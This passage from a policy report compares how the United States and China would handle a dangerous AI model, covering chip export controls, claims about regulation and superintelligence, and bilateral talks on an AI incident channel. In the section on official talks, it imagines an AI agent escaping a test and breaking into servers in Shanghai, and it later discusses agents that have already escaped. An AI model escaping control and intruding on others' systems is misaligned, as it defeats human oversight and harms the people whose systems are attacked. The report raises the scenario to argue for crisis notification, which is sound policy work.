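**In the United States**, no federal law requires the company to tell anyone. California requires the company to follow its own safety framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment with the model, but the state's duty to report incidents mostly begins after harm has occurred. The company would probably contact federal officials anyway, given what happened to Anthropic. If the NSA takes the full 30 days, the release is delayed by at least 20 days, and by more if trusted partners then need time with the model. Meanwhile, the clearinghouse can help the software maker send patches to the water plants. If the company refuses to wait, officials can ask it to limit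 the release, or the Commerce Department can try another export directive.

A biological danger would be harder to classify, because the NSA's benchmark measures only hacking. The company could ask CAISI for a test, but it would have no 30-day procedure to follow under the June order.

**In China**, the company has no clear duty to report the danger either, but officials who learn of it can withhold the registration that a public chatbot needs. Their assessment focuses on content and may well miss the danger. The maker of the pump software can report the flaw only after someone tells them about it.

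So the United States has the better process for following up a worrying test result with a technical check and a patch, while China has firmer legal power to stop a public launch. Both depend heavily on developers reporting problems. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, which could change that in the United States because they would test models themselves, including before internal use.

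If the same developer were about to publish the weights, the American framework would not apply. Chinese officials might get to examine the model under the new export rules if it is large or capable enough. In either country, those ten days are the only chance to stop the release.

### What chip controls do to both sides' incentives

US-led controls have kept the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines out of China for years. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such centres abroad for access to chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this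 access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The controls make self-sufficiency more urgent for Beijing. In measure 2 of the Opinions, the leadership calls for mastering key technologies through the "new nationwide system", in which the state mobilises money and researchers. Reuters linked the document's support for high-tech industry to rivalry with the United States. The controls probably also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights, because customers can then run the models on their own machines instead of on the companies' chips.

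When chips are scarce, safety testing also takes up a larger share of a laboratory's computing capacity. A thorough test that takes 20,000 chip-days would use two days of total capacity at a laboratory with 10,000 chips, and ten days at one with 2,000. This gives a Chinese company that is already behind a strong reason to skip the test.

A longer lead over China makes early access to American models more useful to Washington. Suppose trusted partners get an American model a month before its release, and an equivalent open-weight model from China appears six months after the release. The partners have seven months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same abilities. If chip controls stretch the gap between the two releases to a year, they have thirteen months.

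But a lead over China does not remove the pressure on American developers, because their closest competitors are one another. The US government also worries about holding them back, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that release limits could let Chinese rivals win. Some chips also get past the US controls. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

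### "China regulates AI and the United States does not"

China has binding AI rules. Companies there must register public chatbots before launching them, and regulators enforce this requirement. The strongest reason not to infer much from this is that the rules mainly concern content rather than dangerous abilities.

The second premise, that the United States has no binding rules, is true only in the sense that no federal statute was written for advanced AI. California's law reaches most of the leading American developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. The June directive was also binding, whatever its legal merits.

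The claim is right about content. The United States has nothing like China's political tests for chatbots, and its constitution would probably forbid them. But the claim may be backwards on dangerous abilities. In June 2026 the American government made a company withdraw a model because of a suspected hacking risk, and there seems to be no public case of China doing the same. This does not show that the American system is better regulation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

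### "China pursues applications and the United States pursues superintelligence"

This claim matters because people infer from it that the United States could slow down without losing a race if China is not trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

AI Plus, with its adoption targets, pilot bases and factory agents, is the best evidence that Beijing puts applications first. The Opinions do not set a goal of building general or superhuman intelligence. But measure 10 also calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, and measure 1, in Xinhua's text, calls for "disruptive" research at the world frontier.

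The case that Chinese companies lack this ambition is much weaker. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, though his speech may partly have been marketing, since he was also selling cloud computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described general intelligence as the company's aim. A company would not build models with more than 2 trillion parameters only for industrial tasks such as inspecting textiles.

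The claim about the US describes American companies well. In December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control "as we approach superintelligence", Hashim and colleagues report. The claim describes the American government less well, even though the government has a Super Intelligence Force. Trump's June order covers faster adoption by government and industry, computer security and staying ahead of other countries, but sets no goal of building superintelligence.

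The claim thus compares China's government with America's companies. Both governments want wide adoption and technical leadership, and leading companies in both countries want to build much more capable systems. The largest difference may be access to chips. Chinese developers that concentrate on cheap, useful models may be doing so because they are short of chips, and their plans could change if they had more. It is therefore risky for Washington to assume either that China would not follow if it could or that Beijing has already entered an all-out race.

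### Official talks and what the two could share

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI among the promising areas for cooperation. In September 2026 the two leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Chan reports that by mid-October their governments had made progress in talks on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents that could threaten national security.

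A notification channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into servers in Shanghai. Chinese security officials might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. If they received a message within an hour explaining that the agent was out of control, which addresses it was using and how to block it, they would have a reason to wait. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to warn each other about accidents that could detonate a nuclear weapon.

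In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues judged research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They concluded that shared protocols and methods for verifying what AI developers are doing may be suitable for cooperation. By these criteria, a government could explain how it isolates a model during an evaluation, but would be reluctant to share the questions in a classified hacking benchmark because they might teach a rival how to attack.

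Incident warnings fall in between. A useful warning has to identify the systems at risk, which is enough to show the other side where to look for a flaw. Each government might therefore wait until its own hospitals and power companies have installed the patch before warning the other. That delay would defeat the purpose of a warning about an agent that has already escaped, so the two sides would benefit from agreeing on separate deadlines for reporting escapes and newly found flaws.

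Crisis communication also requires both governments to take each other's calls. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
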